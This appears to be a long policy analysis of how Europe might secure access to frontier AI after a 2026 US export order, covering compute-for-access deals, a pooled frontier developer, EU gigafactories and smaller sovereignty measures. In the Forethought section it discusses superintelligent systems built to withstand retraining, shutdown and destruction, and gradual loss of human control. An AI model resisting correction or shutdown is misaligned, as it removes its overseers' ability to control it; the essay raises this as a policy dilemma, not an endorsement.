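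Leicht argues that Washington would trade for these things because AI multiplies the capacity a country already has. If, for illustration, American industry had a capacity of 100, allied industry 60 and Chinese industry 180, the United States alone would need AI that multiplied output 1.8 times as much as China's AI did to match Chinese production. With its allies, it would need only 1.13 times as much. Allied factories are therefore worth most when the AI race is close. Leicht admits that they would be worth much less if AI let the United States build new factories quickly, but would not expect American planners to stake everything on that.

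Europe's influence has traditionally come from its large market, which may matter less to AI developers. A software company can sell one more licence at almost no cost, but an AI developer needs scarce chips to serve each extra customer. In *Cut Off*, Leicht therefore expects developers to become selective about which countries they serve. Falling prices do not help a country that needs the best model, because only older models get cheaper. Juijn similarly argues that if compute were severely short, American companies would have less reason to accept the EU's AI Act for the sake of European customers.

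Leicht wants governments to negotiate early because he expects the terms to worsen, and domestic politics to get in the way, as AI grows more important. He warns in *Forging a Pax Silica* that a deal affecting 1 per cent of GDP is already hard to make, and that one affecting 20 per cent would be much harder once voters and companies were paying attention. The strategy is also attractive because modernising factories helps established industries and their workers, and the investment would still be useful if AI progress stalled. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise finds the most realistic opening for middle powers in physical and industrial AI, though it puts more stress on being able to switch suppliers.

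Leicht sees a serious weakness in his own plan. The United States is trying to bring home the same industries it looks to its allies for. An ally might expand a factory for American customers and then lose them, or share its technology and create a competitor. European machine makers have already experienced this with China.

### Caffarra's objection to sharing industrial know-how

A later Leicht essay, "Alliance Engine", extends the bargain to manufacturing. The economist Cristina Caffarra describes the proposal in a critique, *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). By her account, American developers would supply the models, and European manufacturers would supply the data and expertise. Governments would encourage joint ventures and relax the rules on industrial data. Neither side could then pressure the other, because each would need what the other had. She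 also notes that Leicht now concedes that hosting foreign data centres is "not a geopolitical strategy".

In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) argues that such a bargain would hand over the most valuable thing European industry has. A model embedded in a manufacturer would take in its processes, trade secrets, contracts, prices and margins, and would run on an American company's cloud. She doubts that this information would stay local. Her economic argument is that profits go to the party with the better alternative. Once a factory runs on one model and one cloud, its owner has no alternative, and no contract lasts long enough to protect the owner.

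In a textbook bargaining model, each party gets what it could earn without the other, plus half of what remains of their joint earnings. Suppose a manufacturer and a developer could earn 100 together, while alone the manufacturer could earn 30 and the developer 10. The manufacturer would then receive 60. If integration left the manufacturer unable to operate without the developer's AI model, its fallback would drop to zero and its share to 45. Leicht in effect claims that the developer's fallback would drop too. If both fell to zero, each would get 50. The dispute is therefore about which party could more easily do without the other. That would usually be a developer with customers in many countries, unless the manufacturer kept a second supplier ready.

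Leicht's earlier *Import Imperatives* offers a partial answer. It advises countries to buy from several developers and to own the software that connects models to their work, so that they can replace one model with another. Such software would protect the manufacturer's fallback, but it would not retrieve know-how that a developer had already absorbed. Caffarra can also point to the European businesses that built on American search engines and app stores. They expected fair terms, and she argues that they did not get them.

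She also asks who pays for proposals like these. Europe 2031 reports that most contributors worked in their free time, that the Arq Foundation paid for items such as the website and translation, and that no money came from the AI industry. The group does include investors in European AI companies.

### The terms of a compute-for-access deal

The most concrete proposal is "compute-for-access", in which a country hosts data centres for a developer and the developer guarantees the country use of its models. Leicht said in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, that no existing data-centre deal contained such a guarantee. The ban on Fable 5 was in force at the time.

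Leicht proposes that the host country sign a deal with the developer or its cloud company and leave the US government out. The US government tends to reopen technology agreements over unrelated disputes, as it did in December 2025 when it brought food standards into talks with Britain. The host country would offer a site, fast permits and reliable power, possibly at a subsidised price. The company would pay for the building and the chips. Speed would be the main attraction for the company, and Leicht thinks one gigawatt within one to two years would be a good basis for a deal. Developers are also short of compute, face local opposition to data centres at home, and might like to depend less on a single government.

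In return, the developer would promise commercial parity, meaning that any model on general sale in the United States would also be on sale in the host country. The promise would not cover models restricted to selected companies or government agencies. Leicht expects that European organisations will have to meet American security standards to use these, including limits on their ties to China.

If the company broke its promise, the host could cut the power and leave the company with an expensive, idle building. If the US government forbade the company to keep its promise, the host would depend on the company to lobby for an exemption. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, doubted that the government would listen once it saw a security threat. Leicht answered that officials would rarely think a model safe enough for every American business but too dangerous for a close ally.

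A deal on these terms would not have helped Europe in June 2026. The order cut off access to Fable 5 for Americans and foreigners alike, which Leicht himself called compatible with parity. Parity would not have covered Mythos 5 either, since it was never on general sale. The guarantee would help against an order that cut off foreigners but not American customers.

Locating data centres in Europe would not settle whose law applies to them either. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Jo Caudron argues that American-run systems always remain subject to American law, so nobody can honestly guarantee access to them. According to Science|Business, the Commission similarly considers that the "sovereign" cloud services of American companies remain exposed to foreign laws and to disruption. Juijn would also prefer European owners but thinks there is no longer enough time for that, and defends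 American-built data centres as an intermediate solution. Chatham House partly agrees, judging that domestic data centres bring partial gains in sovereignty even when foreign firms build them.

Leicht's import essay separates three dangers that a contract should address. A supplier might raise its prices, and the remedy is being able to switch to another. It might cut volumes during a shortage, so the country needs capacity in several places, some of it at home. Or it might cut the country off completely. No contract can prevent that, so Leicht recommends secure domestic computing for national-security work and a weaker but friendly developer, such as Mistral, as a fallback. Chatham House adds that governments should write down the conditions under which either side may suspend the arrangement, and should keep enough expertise to leave it.

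### A one-gigawatt example

Suppose a European government offers a site for a one-gigawatt data centre. For scale, IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic rented more than 300 megawatts of capacity from SpaceXAI, with about 220,000 Nvidia chips. Newer chips each draw more power, so a new site with the same power capacity would hold fewer.

| Item | Estimate | Basis |
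|---|---|---|
| Construction and chips | $50 billion to $75 billion | tokenandoai |
| Number of chips | 500,000 to 730,000 | Planned French campus; IDC's figures scaled up |
| Electricity a year | 8.8 terawatt-hours | One gigawatt running without a break |
| Subsidy of ten cents per kilowatt-hour | About €880 million a year | Electricity use times subsidy |
| Cost of an idle month | About $1 billion | $60 billion spread over five years |
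| Share of world AI compute | 3.3 per cent of the early 2026 total, 0.3 per cent of the 2031 total | Europe 2031's forecast |

The subsidy is generous, but over five years it would equal about a tenth of the construction cost or less. Governments would find it harder to offer speed than money. European approvals take about 48 months on average, according to Negele and colleagues, and Leicht allows 18 to 24 months to build a large data centre. If construction had to wait for approval, a site agreed today would open in the second half of 2032. To offer what Leicht thinks developers want, a government would need a site with a grid connection and most of its permits already in place.

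The threat to cut the power is weaker than the loss of $1 billion a month suggests. It has no force until the company has spent the money, and OpenAI has already gone back on parts of its plans in Britain and Norway. Once the building exists, the loss falls on its owner, so a developer that rents space, as Anthropic does from SpaceXAI, would suffer less unless its lease obliged it to keep paying. Cutting the power would punish the company without restoring European users' access, and would also take away any local computing that the site provided.

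The host's bargaining position would also weaken over time. One gigawatt equals a thirtieth of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026 but would be less than a three-hundredth by 2031. This supports Leicht's advice to negotiate early and is a reason to insist on a guarantee that lasts as long as the site. A right to buy a model is also of little use if the developer has no spare capacity to run it. Reserving a fifth of the site for domestic customers would secure at least 100,000 chips, though the company would surely ask for something in exchange.

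### Forethought's two-stage plan

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, takes the bargaining strategy much further. Its argument starts from the prospect that the United States could control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In its illustration, the United States ends up producing 99 per cent of world GDP. Forethought therefore argues that middle powers must use their leverage while the United States still needs their help to stay ahead of China.

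In stage one they would preserve as much economic and military strength as possible. They would insist on the same commercial access as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. To get it, they would host data centres, buy large stakes in AI companies once these go public, and support American foreign policy. They would also build factories and robots, and keep any nuclear deterrent they have. If Washington still refused access, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later they might demand "kill switches" on American data centres, so that allies could destroy the centres if the United States became strong enough to do without allies and withdrew access.

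The Chinese option is hard to reconcile with the other proposals. Leicht wants the United States to remain the preferred partner, and in Europe 2031, Europe's drift towards China prompts the ultimatum over ASML. Forethought accepts that the threat is far outside what politicians would consider today.

Stage two is meant to protect middle powers if stage one fails. They would demand that superintelligent systems refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, whoever gave the order. The systems could still make Americans richer than everyone else. Europe might become relatively poor while its citizens grew rich in absolute terms and kept their own laws. The United States would give up only the option of dominating other countries, which Forethought hopes it does not much value.

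Forethought doubts that anyone could make this binding, because the refusal would have to survive every attempt to undo it, including retraining the system, switching it off, building a stronger one, passing new laws, or sending the army to destroy its data centres. An AI that could withstand all of these would hold political and military power permanently, and Forethought expects that Americans might find the idea insane. Checking compliance would be just as hard. Inspectors could perhaps examine how a developer trained a model, but that would not tell them whether people and other AI systems could together overpower it later, which Forethought compares to predicting "who would win this civil war".

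It therefore expects any handover to be gradual, with no clear moment when humans lose the ability to take back control. Middle powers would lose influence with every year they waited. Forethought suggests they start with smaller requests: that the United States disclose the behavioural rules for powerful AI in its government, and that developers design military AI to obey international law.

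## The case for building frontier AI in Europe or with allies

Even if a developer guarantees access to its models, the developer or the US government could break that guarantee. A foreign developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model that a country has already downloaded, but it may decide not to publish the better models the country will later need. Fully secure access would require a frontier developer that answers to European or allied governments.

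European governments have acted on similar reasoning before. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis afterwards. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that this possibility was enough for Europe to pay for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. Doing the same for AI would be harder because frontier models fall behind within months, while navigation satellites remain useful for years, so Europe would have to keep paying for successors.

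### Leicht's $500 billion plan

Leicht had advised middle powers to import AI rather than build it, but within days of the June order he published a plan for building it, *The Moonshot* (2026). It argues that a country needs its own model at almost any price if the best models bring a decisive economic and military advantage and the United States cannot be relied on to share them.

Leicht had doubted both premises. The June order weakened his doubts about the second, because it cut off American allies although officials had not meant to hurt them and had apparently not thought about them. Being economically important to another government protects a country only if that government considers what it would lose by harming it, and Leicht no longer trusts the Trump administration to do so. This is also a problem for his bargaining strategy. He still calls access deals the best option for now,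 and he accepts that some readers will take his plan as proof that building is hopeless.

No government could pay for the project or withstand American pressure alone. Leicht names the EU, Canada and Australia as likely founders. Europe would bring the largest economy and tax base, Canada would bring researchers, and Canada and Australia could host data centres. He would welcome Britain, Japan and South Korea but doubts that they would risk their security ties with Washington. Members would commit most of their money and infrastructure in advance, in a form they could not take back, because the United States would try to tempt them away one by one. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without getting a vote.

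A small group of respected researchers would run the developer like a private company, with offices in several countries. Governments would carry the early risk and own the result, as they did with the aircraft maker Airbus, and could sell some of their shares later. Each member would appoint a "project czar" of ministerial rank, with expert staff, to deal with the company and keep ministries out of technical decisions. The company would absorb people from existing developers such as Mistral, and from Cohere of Canada and Aleph Alpha of Germany, which Leicht already counts as one organisation. He would drop these developers' structures and brands because he thinks top researchers see them as failed contenders.

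Leicht does not say who would hold the finished model's parameters, a serious gap in a plan meant to stop anyone from being cut off. If the parameters stayed in one country, its government would gain the same power over its partners that Washington has now. Giving each member a copy would solve that but give spies more places to steal the model from.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, in data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275 billion to $300 billion |
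| Payments to households, industries and regions to keep political support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting or taking over compute until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Power generation, grid improvements and electricity | $13 billion |
| Use of American coding agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486 billion to $511 billion |

Leicht offers these figures as rough guesses, and some don't hold up well. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, two to three times the total of the salaries he quotes. The $3 billion he allows for electricity would run the finished data centres for only seven or eight months at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Both errors are small compared with the cost of compute, which he puts at around $50 billion per gigawatt. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate about $40 billion, while tokenandoai's estimate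 goes up to $75 billion, which could add another $150 billion to the total.

Rich countries could afford this. Spread over four years, $500 billion is about half a per cent of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia a year. But Leicht expects governments to keep subsidising the developer after that, and perhaps to shield it from American competitors, until it finds enough customers.

Time is a bigger difficulty. Leicht hopes to have a frontier model about two years after launch. The data centres would need two and a half to three times the power of all the AI data centres that Europe 2031 forecasts for the continent at the end of 2026. European approvals take about four years on average. Leicht points out that Germany built terminals for liquefied natural gas within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. Governments can move that fast in an emergency, but they would have to treat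 AI as an emergency too.

### Depending on America to become independent

Although the project would be meant to make its members independent of the United States, it would rely on the country at first. It would need Nvidia's chips, whose export the US government can block. It would also need researchers from American laboratories, who would bring their employers' methods. And it would need American coding agents, which already do much of the work in those laboratories. Anthropic has limited the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones, and other companies may follow.

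Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the members would respond to a US block on chip sales by withholding lithography machines, raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory chips. He hopes that Nvidia, which wants more customers and depends on these supplies, would then lobby for the project. The shield works best while American officials expect the project to fail, so it would weaken as the project succeeded. It would also use up leverage that could otherwise secure access to American models.

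In a reply to Leicht, guywj suggests using that leverage first. Middle powers would pool their supply-chain positions to demand access, and would use the same alliance to build a model only if that failed. Holding the alliance together is the hardest part of either plan, so demanding access first would test whether they can do it before they commit to building a model.

However, Leicht told Reed that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost of building. At that rate, his June estimate has already risen to around $600 billion, and a year of negotiations would add another $200 billion. Failed negotiations would also weaken the coercion shield. If Washington had already ignored the coalition's threats over access to models, it would have little reason to fear the same threats over chips.

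### What a leading training run will cost

Woodward and Rogoyski think frontier training is out of reach for countries that don't already do it. They cite Epoch AI's finding that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

If a leading run costs $1 billion in 2027 and the cost keeps growing 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold a year, a leading run in 2030 would cost about $14 billion to $43 billion. Some projections for late 2027 are as high as $3 billion, which would triple both figures. Growth may also slow as power, capital and data become scarce. If the cost started at $1 billion and grew only 2.2-fold a year, the rate Europe 2031 gives for the world's AI computing capacity, it would reach about $11 billion in 2030.

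A small country could not keep up with this, but countries that pool their budgets might. Even $43 billion is less than 0.2 per cent of the combined annual GDP of Leicht's three founding members. One leading run a year from 2027 to 2030 would cost $23 billion to $60 billion in total, at most about a fifth of what he budgets for chips and data centres. His figure is much larger partly because researchers also need compute for experiments and for running their own coding agents. Another reason is that Epoch AI's estimates include only the cost of the part of a chip's working life that each run uses, whereas a newcomer has to buy the whole chip.

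Pooling does less to answer Woodward and Rogoyski's other objection, that money alone does not buy the know-how leading laboratories have accumulated. Recent American experience supports them. Meta and SpaceXAI have enormous budgets and plenty of chips, but Leicht reports that infighting has troubled Meta's AI laboratory and that SpaceXAI has been renting computing power to Anthropic, one of its rivals. A coalition of governments would have to do better than these companies on its first attempt, with less experience and under pressure from Washington.

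### Following the leaders at a distance

A "fast follower" aims to stay a steady interval behind the frontier, which is far cheaper than keeping up with it. Matching the leaders' model from a year ago costs less because that model took less computing to train than their latest one, and because the computing needed to match a given model has been halving every eight months as methods improve.

| Lag behind the leaders | Cost of the final training run in 2030 |
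|---|---|
| None | $14 billion to $43 billion |
| Six months | $5 billion to $14 billion |
| One year | $2 billion to $4.3 billion |
| Two years | $0.3 billion to $0.4 billion |

Accepting a one-year lag would therefore cut the cost of the training run to between a tenth and a seventh of the original. Cheaper chips would reduce it further. But the follower would still have to pay for experiments and staff. The calculation also assumes that the follower learns the leaders' better methods, so following will cost more if laboratories guard them more closely.

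Leicht rejects fast following as an answer to the danger he describes. If the United States withheld its best models, followers could no longer train on those models' answers or see what they were trying to match, and a second-best model would be too weak anyway. If American models stayed on sale, Europe would do better to import them. He also expects followers to fall further behind, because the leaders would use their coding agents to speed up their research.

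This argument leaves out the cases in between. Access might disappear for a few weeks, as it did in June, or a supplier might raise its prices sharply. A domestic model a year behind the frontier would be useful in either case. Leicht agrees that followers slightly weaken American leverage and are useful where secrecy matters more than top performance, and he would support them through ordinary economic policy. But he would not spend hundreds of billions on an attempt at the frontier that was likely to produce only a follower.

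### Attracting an American laboratory

After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, some Europeans hoped to avoid starting from nothing by persuading the company to move to Europe. Leicht explains why this would not work in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*. Anthropic was about to get access to around a million chips through a single Amazon project, while all the EU's public supercomputers together had about 57,000 AI chips. If the company left, the US government could bar it from American data centres. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and could raise far more money in New York than on any European exchange. Even a public invitation might hurt Anthropic by helping the administration portray it as disloyal.

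Leicht recommends a gradual approach, in which allied democracies attract a sizeable minority of an American developer's compute and business. They could offer long government contracts, investment from pension and sovereign wealth funds, lower corporate taxes and faster permits. They could also relax copyright and privacy rules to let the developer train models there as freely as in the United States. In return, the host countries could tax some of the profits and would gain the same leverage over the company as in a compute-for-access deal.

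But the company would remain American and would still have to obey an order like the one in June. Partial relocation would strengthen Europe's bargaining position, but the model could still be withdrawn.

### What Europe has paid for so far

Mistral is the closest Europe has to a frontier developer. Its main general-purpose models in September 2026 were Mistral Medium 3.5 and Mistral Small 4. That month it raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral calls this the largest equity round by any European technology company. Samsung of South Korea led the round, and the co-leads included the Scaleup Europe Fund, which *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as a European Commission initiative. Luxembourg also invested.

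Mistral raised about $3.4 billion and plans to spend part of it on compute, but its announcement gives no number of chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the price of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, so the whole sum would buy roughly one. SpaceXAI's largest cluster has about 550,000 chips. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, about nineteen times as much as Mistral. Mistral's $3.4 billion is about what a company one year behind the frontier would pay for one final training run in 2030, so Mistral can plausibly keep following the frontier. But the sum is far below the scale that Leicht thinks is needed to reach it.

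The EU's main public effort is a plan for up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models. It opened the bidding on 30 July, offering €10 billion (Associated Press, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026). That sum includes matching money from member states, and the EU hopes private investors will add another €20 billion (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*).

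Much less money is certain. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed €1 billion, which participating states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's post-2027 budget. National contributions look modest so far. France plans to add €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. Portugal has offered up to €200 million, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

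The private consortium has to finance each site entirely in advance, at an estimated €4 billion to €5 billion or more. The EU and member states promise only to buy computing time once the site is running, and the EU's share may not exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment.

| Programme | Announced or hoped for | Money behind it so far |
|---|---|---|
| InvestAI, which includes the gigafactories | €200 billion | About €7 billion of new public money in the plans |
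| AI gigafactories | €30 billion | €1 billion from the EU, at least matched by member states, payable once sites are running |
| Mistral's September round | €3 billion | €3 billion raised from investors |

Even at full size, the gigafactories would not amount to a European frontier project. Earlier plans envisaged about 100,000 chips per site. Seven such sites would have about 700,000, less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks is necessary, and many customers would share them. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that the chips will still be American. Open Future adds that the rules allow large American cloud companies to become anchor customers, and that the services those companies run there may be exempt from the sites' sovereignty conditions. Allowing them in makes the sites easier to finance, because few European customers need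 so much computing power, but part of the new capacity could then serve the companies Europe wants to depend on less.

Bids were originally due on 12 November. On 22 October, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (Economía Digital, 2026) reported that the Commission had received none and had extended the deadline to 3 December. This is weak evidence that companies lack interest, since they often submit such bids at the last moment. At least one group, made up of Nokia, Telia and three other firms, was still preparing a bid for a Nordic-Baltic site in mid-November (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). The Commission now has to choose the winners. It wants the sites running by mid-2028 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026), which leaves about eighteen months to select, approve, finance and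 build them.

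## The case for reducing dependence without chasing the frontier

The EU's gigafactories will run on American chips and may sell much of their capacity to American cloud companies, so spending more on AI does not automatically make Europe less dependent. Some researchers and campaigners would rather tackle the dependence directly, by making sure Europe can cope when a foreign supplier cuts it off, and leave the race for the best model to others.

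Advocates of this approach disagree about which dependence matters. The economist Cristina Caffarra, the technology-policy researcher Frederike Kaltheuner and the EuroStack campaign worry most about dependence on cloud services, office software and online platforms, and think enthusiasts oversell frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that frontier models matter, above all for cyber defence, but think most states should prepare to lose access to them rather than try to build their own.

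### Cloud, software and platforms

Caffarra first wrote about a "EuroStack" in August 2024. A stack is everything a digital service runs on, from chips and data centres to cloud software and applications. In *The ‘Sovereignty’ Narratives That Don’t Help Europe*, Caffarra (2026) complains of "sovereignty overload", in which everyone attaches a favourite cause to the word. One of those causes, according to Caffarra, is access to frontier models.

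Europe's older dependence on US technology has already hurt an institution there, without involving a frontier model. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The path to digital autonomy*, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague lost Microsoft services after the US government imposed sanctions on court officials.

Kaltheuner starts with two of Europe's best-known AI firms, which she described in Jahangir's *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (2026), a podcast debate with Maximilian Negele, who co-wrote both the RAND Europe report and *Europe 2031*. Lovable, whose software lets people build programs by describing them, relies on Anthropic's models and runs mostly on Google's cloud. Much of its revenue therefore goes to American suppliers, which also want to enter its market. DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, trained and ran its own models on European computers,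 but recently signed an agreement with Amazon's cloud division. Kaltheuner called this a "brutal business decision", because Amazon is best placed to serve customers worldwide.

She thinks the market pushes companies this way. The leading closed models come bundled with the three dominant American clouds, so few customers ask European cloud companies to run large open-weight models. Those companies therefore have little reason to buy the necessary hardware, and the next customer who needs such a service finds it only at an American cloud. Kaltheuner and her co-author Leevi Saari therefore warn, in Tech Policy Press' *What Europe’s AI Market Actually Looks Like*, that measures meant to secure sovereignty can entrench dependence. A subsidy for AI start-ups, for instance, partly pays for American models and cloud services.

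The EuroStack programme would use public purchasing to create demand for European suppliers. Kaltheuner puts market rules ahead of any investment. She wants systems to be interoperable, meaning customers can move data and software between suppliers without rebuilding them. She also doubts that one company should be allowed to sell cloud services, models and applications all at once.

Negele replied that European firms choose American clouds because those clouds are better, and that the remedy is ordinary economic policy: more capital for growing companies, easier hiring of foreign engineers, and one set of company rules across the EU. Both explanations can be true, but if Kaltheuner is right about the bundling, better access to capital will not be enough, because a new European cloud company would still lack customers.

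Their deeper disagreement is about the frontier. Like other critics of *Europe 2031*, Kaltheuner doubts its assumption that an economy without the best models falls badly behind. She adds that the scenario also depends on larger models continuing to improve and being worth their extra cost. She regards AI as a more normal technology and finds the evidence too thin to justify a building programme that would need as much electricity as Germany used in 2024. Europe would have more leverage if models became interchangeable and customers could easily switch between them. Negele answered that compute would still matter, because it would determine how intensively a country could use the models. Kaltheuner partly agrees, since she expects the profits to go to whoever owns the data centres. She therefore puts more weight on European ownership of them and less on their location.

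The full EuroStack would be expensive. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) cites an estimate of $300 billion over a decade and calls such plans unfeasible. "Unfeasible" is too strong, because $30 billion a year is about 0.15 per cent of the EU's GDP. It is much less certain that the money would produce services people want to use. *The Sane Insanity of Digital Sovereignty* (Kilcoyne, 2026) predicts higher costs and weaker technology, and argues that mutual dependence protects Europe better. Kaltheuner distrusts that kind of protection, because Europeans once believed that trade in energy made conflict with Russia too costly to happen.

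Some public bodies have begun to switch anyway. *Searching for European Alternatives* (Sarkar, 2026) lists 22 decisions by European authorities since 2005 to leave dominant software products. Authorities cited digital sovereignty in only one of the 15 decisions before 2020, but in six of the seven since then. The list is a selection of prominent cases, so it shows a change in the reasons authorities give but is weak evidence of how many are switching. Most of the decisions concern office software and operating systems, which are easier to replace than cloud services.

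### The EU's technology sovereignty package

The European Commission took up part of this programme on 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order against Anthropic. Its technology sovereignty package contains two proposed laws (the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act), a strategy for open-source software, and a plan for digital technology and AI in the energy sector.

The cloud law would sort cloud and AI services into four levels by how secure they are and how free they are from foreign control. It aims to prevent any supplier from holding a "kill switch" over sensitive public work, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. The law could create the steady public demand that Kaltheuner says is missing.

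Besides the €200 billion for data centres, Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €120 billion more for semiconductors, €100 billion for cloud services, AI and gigafactories, and €2 billion over seven years for open-source software. The Commission hopes to attract most of this money, too, largely from private investors. Jacobin's *Tech Companies Can’t Build Public Digital Sovereignty* (2026) objects that public institutions will gain little autonomy if private companies build and own the replacements.

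Neither law is in force, so the package does not yet give European ministries any legal protection. The European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments can each amend the texts, and they must agree on a final version. The law firm Akin Gump's *EU Tech Package Unveiled* gives 2027 as the working assumption for adoption.

Lobbying over the cloud rules began at once. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion*, Heiber (2026) argues that Europe is shutting American firms out of sensitive work and harming the partnership that transatlantic security depends on. According to TechRadar's *A major shift in how Europe approaches technological sovereignty*, CISPE, a trade body for European cloud companies, worries instead that loopholes will let the big American cloud providers carry on as before.

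Much will depend on how the final text defines a sovereign service. American companies already sell "sovereign" clouds and AI data centres to governments. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares these offers with the concessions that once gave Western oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. The host state kept its formal sovereignty, but the company controlled production. The paper suggests that governments measure how much technology and skill a supplier transfers. The comparison is imperfect, as the paper acknowledges, because oil companies came to extract something the host already had, while AI companies bring the product with them.

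### Woodward and Rogoyski's portfolio

Woodward and Rogoyski want states "never to be helpless". They recommend investments that even a small country could afford and give a rough cost for each.

| Investment | What a government would get | Indicative cost | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference sovereignty | Computers under domestic control that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier withdraws its model |
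| Control of data | Authority over the data that trains and passes through AI systems, and a legal right to audit them | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Foreigners see sensitive data |
| Adapted national models | Open-weight models with extra training on national languages and specialist fields | Under $10 million per model | Global suppliers neglect local needs |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing, and people who can run and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The state cannot judge or use what it has |

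Inference sovereignty is the most important of these for a country that fears a cut-off, and its cost depends on how much work the computers must do. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, an open-weight model it released in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for large clusters imply a price of $30,000 to $50,000 per installed chip, so the equipment for one copy would cost $2 million to $3 million. A budget of $100 million would buy 2,000 to 3,300 chips, enough for 30 to 50 copies. An average EU country of ten million people has roughly ten times as many AI chips. The chips bought with this budget could probably keep essential public services going, but not the whole economy.

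Controlling data is cheap because it mostly takes laws and contracts, but a government needs technical staff to check that suppliers obey them. It works best with domestic computers, because a government can inspect a system in its own building far more easily than one that an American company runs under American law.

Adapted models can be useful without being near the frontier. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. The adapted model does this better than Llama Scout, a model from the American company Meta, according to *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. This approach is most likely to succeed when, as in Ticino, the task is narrow and the documents must stay private.

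Governments need to spend on evaluation and talent to make use of the other measures. Without that spending, a government would not know which open-weight model could replace the one it had lost, or which tasks the replacement would get wrong. People with these skills are also the hardest to find quickly in a crisis.

If all 27 EU members spent $300 million each, the total would be about $8 billion, less than a fiftieth of Leicht's budget for a frontier developer. But Woodward and Rogoyski call the result "a floor, not parity". Sorting security alerts and reviewing code do not require the best model, but attackers with better models could still gain an advantage. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore also want governments to negotiate for access to better models, with advance consultation, exemptions for allies and published criteria for restrictions.

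### AI latency

Ward-Jackson and McBride go further. They want Europe to be able to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis, a capacity they call "AI latency". The term comes from nuclear strategy. Japan, for example, has no nuclear weapons, but it has a large civilian nuclear industry, a stock of separated plutonium and the engineering skill to make a bomb relatively fast.

Their plan is for a coalition of willing countries, each with at least one organisation that knows how to build and adapt open models, such as Mistral in France. The coalition would run a permanent programme to adapt leading open-weight models and distil them, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Members would share data and compute, train specialists, and practise switching between models in their own ministries. They would also agree in advance what counts as a crisis, much as NATO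 members commit under Article 5 to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

A European coalition with experienced staff could presumably train a large AI model from scratch, as a South Korean consortium has done. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* describes how the consortium, led by SK Telecom, trained a model with 519 billion parameters in about four months, including 73 days of initial training on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips.

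However, the American controls of June 2026 lasted eighteen days, so a coalition that had started four months of training on the first day would have finished long after access returned. It would have needed a model that was already running. A country that used its reserve of computers to train a new model also could not use them to run the old one.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails in other ways. A bomb built to an old design still works, while a model falls behind within months. Japan already has its plutonium, but Europe would have to import more chips, possibly from the country that had just cut it off. And a state that might soon have a bomb can frighten an opponent, whereas a spare model can deter a cut-off only by making the cut-off less useful as a means of pressure.

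The trigger would also be hard to define. Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest sudden export restrictions as one possible trigger, but the June order would have qualified even though older models kept running and the disruption was brief. A rule based on which public services had stopped working, and for how long, would avoid launching an expensive programme over a short interruption.

### What a ministry would do when a model disappears

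Take a tax ministry that uses an American model to answer staff questions, check software and sort security alerts. On a Friday night the US government orders the developer to stop serving foreigners. Ordinary continuity plans assume that a supplier will repair a fault, but here the law forbids the supplier to do so. Applied to this case, Woodward and Rogoyski's advice would lead to roughly these steps:

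1. **Find out what has stopped.** Buying the same model through another cloud would not help. In June, customers of the big cloud platforms lost access together with everyone else, because the order bound the developer. The developer's older models might still work, as they did then.
2. **Secure unfinished work.** AI agents may have stopped halfway through a task. Staff withdraw the agents' passwords and permissions, then complete or undo what they had begun.
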